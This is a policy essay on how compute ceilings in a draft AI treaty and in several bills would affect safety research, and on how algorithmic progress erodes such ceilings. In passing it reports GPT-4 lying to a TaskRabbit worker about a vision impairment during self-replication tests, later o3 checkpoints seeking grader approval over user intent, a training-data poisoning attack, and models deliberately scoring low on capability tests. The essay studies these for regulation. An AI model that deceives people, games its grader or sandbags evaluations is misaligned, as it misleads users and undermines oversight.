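In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please whatever grades its work. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They then taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader favored.

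OpenAI has not published o3's size, so the computing power used is uncertain. If the model used 200 billion parameters for each token, the team could have trained each version on about 8 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP. Teaching a model a few facts about its grader should take much less. Under the MIRI draft, the study would therefore not need approval, as long as the versions of o3 already existed.

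Producing a new series of versions would be harder. Reinforcement learning on an existing model counts as post-training, which the draft bans above 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek put the cost of turning DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 chip-hours at its price of $2 each. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that would be about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The true figure is probably lower, because chips sit idle more during reinforcement learning. A run like this would be close to the limit, and a much longer one would exceed it. Losing longer runs would set back this line of research, because the behaviour grew stronger as training went on.

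A team could try the experiment on a smaller model. Even if the count includes generating the attempts, an 8-billion-parameter model could be trained with reinforcement learning on about 1.6 trillion tokens before reaching the 10²³ limit. It is not entirely clear whether this limit should apply to a new small model. Scher and colleagues describe it as a restriction on models that predate the agreement, but Article IV applies it to "any post-training run".

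Access is a separate problem, because outsiders cannot download o3 or its intermediate versions. Article IV does not require companies to keep the checkpoints of models they trained before the agreement, or to share them with researchers. An agreement could require companies to preserve these checkpoints from the day negotiations begin. Storage would be cheap, because a copy of DeepSeek-V3's parameters at 16 bits each is about 1.3 terabytes.

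The Sanders-Casar bill could stop the study in two ways. OpenAI probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train o3, so the pause would apply if it covers fine-tuning as well as new models. The ban on deceptive systems also appears to prohibit OpenAI from keeping these versions of o3, regardless of how it used them.

### Testing a new frontier model before release

OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 are an early and well-documented example. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, put early versions of the model into a program that let it run code and hand tasks to copies of itself. The testers wanted to find out whether it could make money and set up further copies on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports that the model was ineffective at this. In another test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots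 out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

Such tests consist mainly of inference. If testers gave DeepSeek-V3 10,000 tasks and it read and wrote a total of 100,000 tokens on each, this would take about 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/45,000 of the computation used to train it. Testers sometimes also fine-tune a model to see whether it is hiding an ability, but usually on only a few examples.

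The MIRI draft would allow pre-release tests, but training GPT-4 took more than ten times the draft's ceiling, so a company could build a new model of that size only under one of the exceptions for approved purposes. Testers would therefore mostly check that permitted models had not become more capable than expected, rather than decide whether the strongest model yet is safe to release. The draft provides for these checks above the approval threshold, where the technical body can ask for the finished model and Article XIII allows evaluations of it.

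The rules cover modified models less well. A company could fine-tune a large model with slightly less than 10²² FLOP, give it a new ability and release it, and Article IV would not require anyone to test the result. A drafter could close this gap by requiring tests before the release of any modified version of a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, however little computation the modification took.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, nobody could start developing a model as large as GPT-4 during the pause. Afterwards, testing would be central, because the agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage and the most advanced ones would need approval before deployment. But the story of GPT-4 claiming to have a vision impairment shows a capacity to deceive humans, so OpenAI would have documented its own violation by publishing it.

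The bill would work better if the agency set a measurable standard, such as a limit on how often a model deceives people in specified tests without being asked to. A model that exceeded the limit could go through the supervised removal that Sanders and Casar describe, and the company would have a reason to run the tests thoroughly.

### Whether findings on small models carry over to large ones

Researchers could do a great deal with small models under either proposal, once the bill's ban on deception is fixed. An opponent of the limits could reply that this work is of little use if large models behave differently. The published evidence on whether they do is mixed and varies by behaviour.

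The poisoning study is good evidence that some findings carry over from small models to larger ones, because the same 250 documents worked on models whose training runs differed in size by a factor of several hundred. But studying only small models could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. In the 600-million-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data. A team that had trained only that model might have expected the attack to need the same share of the data at 13 billion parameters, or about 5,400 documents. The team would have had to train models of several sizes to find out that the number of documents stayed constant.

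In this case, the runs that need no approval would have been enough. If the required share of documents were constant, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 2,900, so the success of 250 already ruled that out. The nine larger runs made the result more convincing but did not change it. However, none of the runs comes close to the scale of the largest current models. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 5,000 times as much compute as training the 13-billion-parameter model.

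Some effects that seemed to need a large or commercial model later appeared in small ones. An earlier study fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on outdated names for American birds, and the model began to answer general questions like someone from the nineteenth century. The effect was much weaker in open models. Clarke and colleagues then added modern bird names as a contrast, and the share of such answers from Qwen3-8B rose from 8.1% to 71.9% when the prompt contained the trigger. Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model half that size, reached 77.3%. The experiments differ, but they suggest that the first study's training method was partly why the effect was weak in small models.

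The same paper also shows that models differ in more than size. Given 100,000 of the German teacher's number lists and no ordinary ones, Gemma answered in German 74% of the time in one run. Qwen, with twice as many parameters, never exceeded 4% in a similar test. A regulator who wants to know whether a result is general should ask for tests on several kinds of model as well as several sizes.

The objection has the most support when it concerns abilities. In a 2022 survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do three-digit arithmetic until their training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Working through a problem step by step began to help only at around 10²³ FLOP. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps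 came from scoring methods that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Training methods have also improved since then, so smaller models can now do these tasks. But a safety test on a model that is not capable of planning a deception gives no evidence about whether a stronger model would try to deceive.

In the o3 study, all the versions were the same size, and more reinforcement learning changed their behaviour. A team that used a small model with little of this training might miss the behaviour and wrongly attribute its absence to the model's size.

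The MIRI draft's main answer is that researchers could keep using existing large models and post-train them with up to 10²³ FLOP. This answer is convincing for fine-tuning studies. Repeating the largest of the number-list experiments on DeepSeek-V3 would take about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/280 of the approval threshold. Researchers could find an effect in a small model and check it in a large one the same week.

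The answer is weaker for studies of how a model's first training shapes it. Researchers can partly get around this by resuming an existing model's training, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. They chose Pythia because its developers had published the code, intermediate checkpoints and other files needed to continue exactly where training left off. Few developers of large models publish all of that. Some studies, such as the comparison of models trained with and without dangerous biology data, need models trained from scratch, because a model may not fully forget what it has already learned.

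For these studies, a licence could allow a few runs above the ordinary limits if smaller experiments come first. The team would submit results from at least three sizes of model and state in advance what each explanation predicts for the large one. In the poisoning study, the competing predictions for the largest model would have been 250 and 5,400 poisoned documents. If the small runs have settled the question, as they had in that study, the regulator can refuse the large run without much loss. If the small runs leave the question open and the answer matters for safety, the regulator has a specific reason to permit the large run.

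## Measuring how fast better algorithms weaken a ceiling

A study that needs special permission under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP may fall well below it a few years later, because better training methods get the same result from less computation. A dangerous project could fall below the ceiling for the same reason. Whoever drafts the limit therefore needs to know how fast algorithmic efficiency (the capability that a given amount of training computation yields) is growing.

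### The arithmetic of a fixed ceiling

Suppose efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years, a run of C FLOP produces a model that would have taken C × gᵗ FLOP with the methods of the starting date. That larger number is the run's effective compute. If the ceiling stays at C, the models it permits become more capable every year. To keep their capability constant, the ceiling has to fall:

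ceiling after t years = C / gᵗ

If algorithms become more efficient by a factor of g each year, a ceiling has to fall by a factor of R in log R / log g years to keep pace. If g is 3, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP has to fall to 10²² in log 100 / log 3, or 4.2, years. If g is 6, it has to fall that far in 2.6 years. The table starts from 10²⁴ FLOP and uses four rates from the studies discussed below.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Ceiling after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years until 10²² |
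|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²² | 6.2 |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 4.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 |
| 9 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 |

If the ceiling were 10²² FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit on small clusters would no longer help to enforce it, because 16 undeclared H100s can reach that total in about a week. To make a run of that size take two years, governments would have to lower the cluster limit to less than a fifth of one chip.

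If the thresholds stay unchanged, then after the same 4.2 or 2.6 years, a run just below 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one from the largest run the draft allowed on its first day.

The table assumes that efficiency grows at the same constant rate for runs of every size and that the draft's ban on algorithm research has no effect. MIRI expects FLOP to track capability better while an agreement restricts algorithms and, to some extent, data. If the ban halved the pace, so that a threefold gain took two years instead of one, the ceiling would reach 10²² after 8.4 years.

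### Estimating the rate from past models

The simplest way to estimate g is to choose a level of performance and find the smallest training run that reached it each year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did this for image recognition. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted equations to hundreds of past models, relating a model's error in predicting text to its size, training data and date. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given error halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. MIRI bases its allowance for better algorithms on this estimate.

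*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability by test results instead. Most tests become too easy within a year or two, so no single test covers a long period. The paper therefore combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It assumes that a model's score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and that the score is 50% when the two are equal. It then calculates the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

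The next step was to separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods and data. They had enough data to do this for three generations of Meta's Llama models, and k averaged 0.168. They calculated b for the leading models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Raising b by that much has the same effect as multiplying the computation by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6.

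This figure of 6 is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of about 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20. With a lower k, extra computation seems to add less capability, so better methods have to explain more of the progress. Over all three generations, the range is from 1, meaning no gain, to 50. Following the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones gave a central estimate of 9 and a range from 3 to 40. A drafter who plans for the ceiling to reach 10²² in 2.6 years should allow for 3.3 years if the yearly gain is 4, or 1.5 years if it is 20.

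The same analysis suggests how much a ceiling would slow progress if nobody lowered it. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone would have added about 0.3, more than half as much, with training computation held fixed. At that rate, models would take three and a half years to improve as much as they did from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The team also found that its capability scale predicts METR's time horizons fairly well. By that conversion, a gain of 0.3 units would triple the length of the tasks that models can complete.

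All of these methods measure how quickly the computing power needed for a known capability falls. A ceiling is meant to prevent capabilities that no model has yet shown, and the past rate may be a poor guide to those. Nobody knows how many FLOP the methods of 2012 would have needed to write a working computer program, and the number might be astronomical. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* argues on similar grounds that efficiency may often grow faster before a capability first appears than afterwards.

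Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. This figure measures price, which also falls when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. A drafter who mistook it for g would cut the ceiling a hundredfold in 1.8 years, without evidence that the computation needed had fallen as far.

### Whether the rate is rising

A schedule that lowers the ceiling by a fixed percentage each year will be too slow if efficiency growth speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That figure covers progress from all causes, including larger runs, so it does not show how much g rose.

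More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) released in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting unseen text after its first training and before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

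This does not justify multiplying g by seven, because loss also falls when a company trains larger models or uses better data. The test material came from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code of that kind would probably do better on it even if its algorithms were no better.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably comes from AI systems helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. If algorithmic efficiency also began improving twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the ceiling would have to fall to 10²² in 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

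Under a ban, the rate of algorithmic progress would depend partly on whether laboratories could still use agents for research on algorithms. The rate would also be harder to measure, because the method used by Ho and colleagues relies on a steady supply of new leading models, which a ban would cut off. In their simulations, the method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without any acceleration.

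### Gains that appear mainly in large runs

The arithmetic so far has assumed that a better method saves the same share of computation in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, removed modern improvements one at a time, and measured how much extra computation each model then needed to reach the same error.

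Most of the improvements each saved less than half the computation. Together they made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design for language before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Including published estimates for better data and for other changes that the team could not test brings the total gain from 2012 to 2023 to about 76-fold. The 2024 estimate for the same period was 22,000-fold.

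The size of the runs may explain much of the difference. When Gundlach and colleagues set a lower target error, which takes a larger run to reach, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. They extrapolated the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023, where switching from LSTMs to early transformers would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data would cut it by another factor of 3.7 at that size, and the remaining improvements would cut it by a factor of 2.6. Together these come to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year, and 88% of it (on a logarithmic scale) comes from the two changes whose benefits depend on size.

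This is a long extrapolation from very small models, and the team warns that the result is sensitive to how well LSTMs improve with size. The 2024 paper also tried equations in which the benefit of better methods could change with size, and concluded that the effect was negligible. But in historical records, the largest runs usually also used the newest methods, so it is hard to separate the effects of size and method with a statistical fit. Controlled experiments avoid that problem. Ho and colleagues assumed no dependence on size because they had too little data to test for it.

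Others have also separated improvements that need large runs from those that do not. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a 2025 study by Sanderson and others found that particular components gave modest gains, such as 1.7-fold. It estimated that moving from LSTMs to transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 20 to 50 at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, and suggested that the benefit of such major changes might depend on scale. It now seems likely that some gains depend on scale, but it is much less clear how much they do so between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI draft's limits lie.

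If the gain from better algorithms depends at all on the size of the training run, that would complicate a law that tied the ceiling to "the rate of algorithmic progress". For example, in a series of ever larger models that, like DeepSeek-V3, use only some of their parameters for each token, the advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the advantage over ordinary transformers of the same date stays at a factor of two. The law would have to specify which older method to use for comparison and the size of run at which to compare the two.

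*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to show that the measured gain from better algorithms depends on the size of the training run used for the comparison. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. However, part of that gain exists only because the 2026 run was larger. If the company instead tried the 2026 methods at 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

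The second figure is the one that matters for a fixed ceiling. At 3.3 a year, a hundredfold gain takes 3.8 years, and at 2.5 it takes five. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. If so, their runs grow little between measurements and the error is small. The error could be larger for a regulator who measured g on models of 10²⁶ FLOP and applied it to a ceiling of 10²⁴, because some of the newest methods might help much less in the smaller run. A regulator could avoid this by comparing old and new methods in runs at the ceiling, which would cost around a million dollars each by MIRI's estimate.

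### Laboratories held to small runs

If the gains from better algorithms grow with the size of the run, a laboratory limited to small runs benefits less from each new method than a company without limits. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade in which chips improved 32-fold.

No proposal would confine researchers to runs that small, though. The MIRI draft's approval threshold is close to the size at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 3,360-fold gain. A university group working below that limit would have most of the known benefit of better algorithms, but it would miss any later method that helped only in runs of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations.

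Low limits on computing power also make some discoveries harder. A method can look useless or even harmful in a small run but help in a large one, so a laboratory that could not try it at full size might discard it. For capabilities research, that would serve the purpose of a ban. But a team working on safer training could also discard a method whose drawbacks would have been negligible in a large model.

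Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow progress in algorithms as well. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show how this might happen:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of training computation, in suitable units. While A is smaller than T, capability rises in proportion to A. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until someone does a larger training run. Under a permanent ceiling, T could not grow, so the gains would stop once A reached T.

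The same appendix gives a reason for doubt. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their budgets kept growing and they needed such methods. If budgets were fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP, they would presumably look for methods that worked well at that scale. Barnett's figures also support this doubt, since even the transformer, whose benefit grows with size, took only small experiments to develop. A ceiling would probably slow the growth in efficiency somewhat, but a drafter should not rely on that slowdown to keep the ceiling effective.

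### Gains that a training ceiling misses

Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would have one advantage over a FLOP ceiling, which lets laboratories train more capable models as pretraining methods improve. Better methods would instead bring a laboratory to the loss-based limit sooner, because loss measures how well a model predicts text.

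In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

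Kaplan also thinks companies could change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And if a limit applied only to pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

A FLOP ceiling counts computation used for reinforcement learning the same as any other. The change from conventional to reasoning models gave about the same gain as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. That equals about two years of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year, or 15 months if they improve sixfold. The MIRI draft's post-training limit restricts how much of this work a laboratory can do, but better methods weaken that limit too, and none of the estimates above gives a separate rate for post-training. A new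 method could also be applied to one of the large existing models, which would be a stronger base than any new model could provide.

Longer reasoning at inference adds nothing to the training count. If DeepSeek-V3 writes 100,000 tokens on a problem instead of 1,000, it uses a hundred times as much computation, but one H100 could still do this in little more than a minute. Reasoning models cost more to run than conventional ones, but a commenter discussing the forum post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2026) accepts that the tasks models do today cost very little in absolute terms. If such a task were catastrophically dangerous, the price of the extra inference would offer little protection.

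The post's title gives the highest estimate in this debate, a 60-fold yearly gain for developers catching up with a capability that others have already reached. These developers can learn from the stronger model's outputs, which a pioneer cannot do. Ho and colleagues left models trained this way out of their estimate of 6, because the FLOP in the final run do not include the computation that went into the stronger model. Their figure may therefore be too low for a laboratory that trains small models on a large model's answers.

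This source of gains should shrink under a ban. With no new large models, the best teachers would be the ones that existed when the ban began, and copying them would mainly bring small models closer to their level. For the first few years, though, a laboratory working below the ceiling could improve much faster than the rates in the table. Stopping large training runs earlier would lower the level it could reach.

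### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outsiders usually have to guess how much computation went into a commercial model. Kaplan says that most Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, that many took considerably less, and that public estimates had typically been too high. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification that backslashN cites.

Anthropic had given a similar indication in 2025, when it told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison reproduces the note. The company expected its future models to be much bigger. More than a year later, most of them were still below 10²⁶ FLOP, although they were far more capable.

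Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with the evidence that companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and it strengthens the case for limiting a company's total research computation as well as the size of its largest run.

The disclosure also provides a current starting point for the erosion formula. If a Claude model needed 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 and efficiency kept growing threefold a year, a laboratory could train its equal with 10²⁴ FLOP by early 2031. At sixfold a year, it could do so by the middle of 2029. If the model needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead, the dates would be about the beginning of 2030 and the end of 2028.

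Anthropic's strongest models may have needed more compute than the disclosed figure. One reply to backslashN points out that the statement covers only "most" models, so it may not include larger ones such as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. The commenter, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods developed since then would reduce this to about 10²⁶. If so, a single year's improvements could reduce the compute needed for even the largest models to the disclosed figure.

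backslashN's main concern is with a proposal called Plan A, which would let researchers publish better algorithms because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. The less computation a strong model takes, the smaller the clusters that governments have to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s, a size that MIRI's team is unsure inspectors could detect, would need more than three years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. After a hundredfold gain in efficiency, it could produce an equally capable model in 12 days.

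## Revising the limits

If better algorithms can make a computing limit a hundred times too generous within a few years, its drafters also have to decide how it will change. They can let an official change it, schedule changes in advance, or state it in a unit that accounts for better algorithms. They can also try to slow algorithmic progress so that the original limit stays adequate for longer.

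### Emergency orders under the MIRI draft

Article III of the MIRI draft agreement lets the Director-General, who heads the Coalition Technical Body, act immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that governments must monitor and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Each Council member has a veto, and the Council would start with two members, the United States and China.

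Thirty days may be enough to respond to a sudden discovery, but the power is less suited to gradual progress, because algorithms that improve threefold a year improve by less than 10% in a month. The draft does not say whether the Director-General may issue the same order again when it expires. If reissuing is allowed, the Council's approval would hardly matter; otherwise, either member could end an emergency measure by withholding approval. The Council appoints the Director-General by consensus for a four-year term, renewable once, so a Director-General who hopes for a second term has a reason not to offend either country.

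Article XIII lets the technical body test models from declared training runs to see whether the thresholds need revising, and these tests would provide most of the evidence for a change. Scher and colleagues want the tests to measure what models can do at different amounts of training computation. They also want the technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better at something dangerous.

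Article XIII may not provide that evidence. Declared runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on the approved list, so testing those models mostly shows what the approved techniques can do. A country that had secretly found a better algorithm would not use it in a declared run. The article also covers only models trained within the agreement's limits, which leaves out the large older models where a new prompting method would matter most. The technical body could download and test some of those models, but it would need additional authority to test the ones companies keep private.

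Article XIV covers larger revisions. The Council could amend the agreement by consensus, while other countries could only recommend changes. A review conference would meet every three years. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they would become 216 times as efficient between conferences. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may need to be shorter.

### How laws and bills change their figures

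The EU AI Act, which is in force, lets the European Commission change its 10²⁵ FLOP presumption without a new law. The Commission consults national experts and adopts a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. As of late 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. It can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users, so an outdated figure does less harm than it would in a ban.

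Figures in the Commission's guidelines are easier to change. The draft guidelines of April 2025 treated 10²² FLOP as a sign that a model was general-purpose, and the final version three months later raised the figure to 10²³. Although this revised a draft rather than a rule in force, it shows how quickly a regulator can change a number when no other institution has to agree.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) leaves changes to its computing threshold to the state legislature. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. As of early December 2026, it had not yet made its first recommendations. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, a year after those recommendations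 are due. An earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency set the threshold by regulation.

Drafters of a ban on dangerous capabilities should not copy either law's revision clause. The European clause is meant to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and the Californian one to keep the definition on frontier models. Both aims can justify raising the threshold as companies train larger models. But a ban needs a lower limit as algorithms improve, so a clause that only told an official to "reflect technological progress" could lead the official to raise a research limit that should be lowered.

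The Sanders-Casar bill may have this problem. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the secretary of the new department would have total authority to define "advanced" AI, with a rolling threshold that could change as the technology advances. This is consistent with the 10²⁵ operations that Stan reports if that is only the starting figure. "Rolling" could mean that the threshold rises to follow the largest models or falls to keep dangerous ones out of reach.

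The 10²⁵ limit would probably stand for at least the first months of the pause, because the department would not yet have a secretary to change it. Roll Call describes an expert board that would advise the department, but Sanders and Casar's summary includes no requirement that the secretary follow its advice or publish reasons. Wilkins reports growing support for the bill among Democrats after their gains in the November elections. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then write the revision procedure more carefully.

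American courts have let officials quickly extend criminal prohibitions, within limits. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug. Congress had required a finding of imminent hazard, listed the factors to consider and set a time limit. A law that let a secretary redefine "advanced" AI without such criteria would be harder to defend in court, especially if violators faced prison.

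U.S. Senator Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (*S. 2938*, 2025) would give its regulator less freedom to revise the limit. According to Congress Docket's summary, the Secretary of Energy could replace the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations by rule, but only with the approval of Congress. Requiring approval protects companies from a sudden change, but a secretary with good evidence of danger would have to wait for Congress, which has passed very little on AI.

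| Text and status | Figure | Who can change it | If the others do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement (example treaty) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Director-General for thirty days, then the Executive Council | The emergency change lapses |
| EU AI Act (law) | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | The Commission's change takes effect |
| California's SB 53 (law) | 10²⁶ operations | State legislature, with yearly advice | The old figure stays |
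| Sanders-Casar bill (bill) | 10²⁵ operations | Secretary of the new department, as Wilkins reports | The secretary's change stands |
| S. 2938 (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | Secretary of Energy, with Congress | The old figure stays |

### A schedule fixed in advance

A treaty could list a lower ceiling for each coming year, based on an assumed rate of algorithmic progress, but none of these texts does so. Such a schedule would let governments make the hard decision once, when they signed, and let laboratories plan around the dates.

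However, any error in the assumed rate compounds. If the schedule assumes a yearly gain of a and the true gain is g, then after t years the largest permitted run is worth (g/a)ᵗ times the original ceiling. Suppose the schedule assumes a threefold gain. If the true gain is sixfold, the ceiling is eight times too high after three years. If a research ban works well and the true gain is only 1.2-fold, the ceiling is about a hundred times too low after five years and needlessly prevents laboratories from running some experiments.

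Yearly steps would also encourage companies to rush to finish large runs each December, before the limit drops. Monthly cuts of about 9% compound to the same threefold reduction over a year and would give companies little reason to rush. Governments would still need to take regular measurements so that they could correct the scheduled rate before any error in it grew.

### Limits in effective compute

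A law could keep its ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP but count effective compute instead of raw compute. The technical body could do this by assigning a multiplier to each technique on the MIRI draft's list of approved techniques. A run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be legal with older methods, but with a technique rated at four it would count as 1.2 × 10²⁴ and exceed the ceiling.

Anthropic has used effective compute in its own safety policy, though only to decide when to test. Early versions called for new evaluations once a model had about four times the effective compute of the last one tested. A rough estimate is good enough for that, because an error would at worst cause an unnecessary or late test. A laboratory would want to challenge the estimate if a criminal prohibition depended on it.

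The multipliers would be hard to set, because techniques overlap. If a laboratory used all the modern improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the combined multipliers would overstate the benefit nearly threefold. The benefit of some techniques also depends on the size of the run. Each new multiplier would still need approval, so a government that wanted to block a lower ceiling could block a higher multiplier instead.

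### Limits on measured capability

A limit on what a model can do does not need to change when algorithms improve, because a laboratory with better algorithms reaches the same limit sooner. But it is difficult to choose how to measure what a model can do. The Sanders-Casar bill already combines a compute figure with banned characteristics.

Kaplan rejected pretraining loss as a common limit in a December 2026 note for Anthropic. The note shows why a broader measure is attractive. On the combined scale from that debate, GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149. A limit of 140 would have allowed GPT-4.5 and stopped o3, whereas a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

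Nobody knows a model's score before training it, so a licence would have to require tests during training, for example each time the computation doubled. Ho and colleagues estimate that doubling the computation with the same methods adds about 0.12 to a model's capability on their scale, roughly a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If the same relation held within a single run, tests at each doubling would catch most models before they went far past the limit. But models often improve noticeably in the last stage of training, so the licence should require runs to stop somewhat before the limit.

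A developer could lower a model's test scores by preparing it poorly, and a model might deliberately do badly. Scores can also change after training. If someone finds a better way to prompt an old model, a university's copy could become illegal without any change to its parameters. A capability limit would need a rule for that case, such as a duty to report the model and restrict access to it.

For licensed research, a FLOP ceiling and a capability test work best together. A laboratory can use the ceiling to check in advance which experiments it may start, and the capability test determines when it must stop. The test would also give the regulator early evidence that the ceiling was out of date.

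### Slowing the algorithms instead

The MIRI draft would also restrict research on better training methods to slow gains in efficiency, which could make revisions rare. If the restrictions reduced the yearly gain to 10%, algorithms would take about 48 years to become a hundred times as efficient, compared with a little over four years if efficiency tripled every year. Scher and colleagues do not predict a rate that low, and the restrictions might slow the gains much less.

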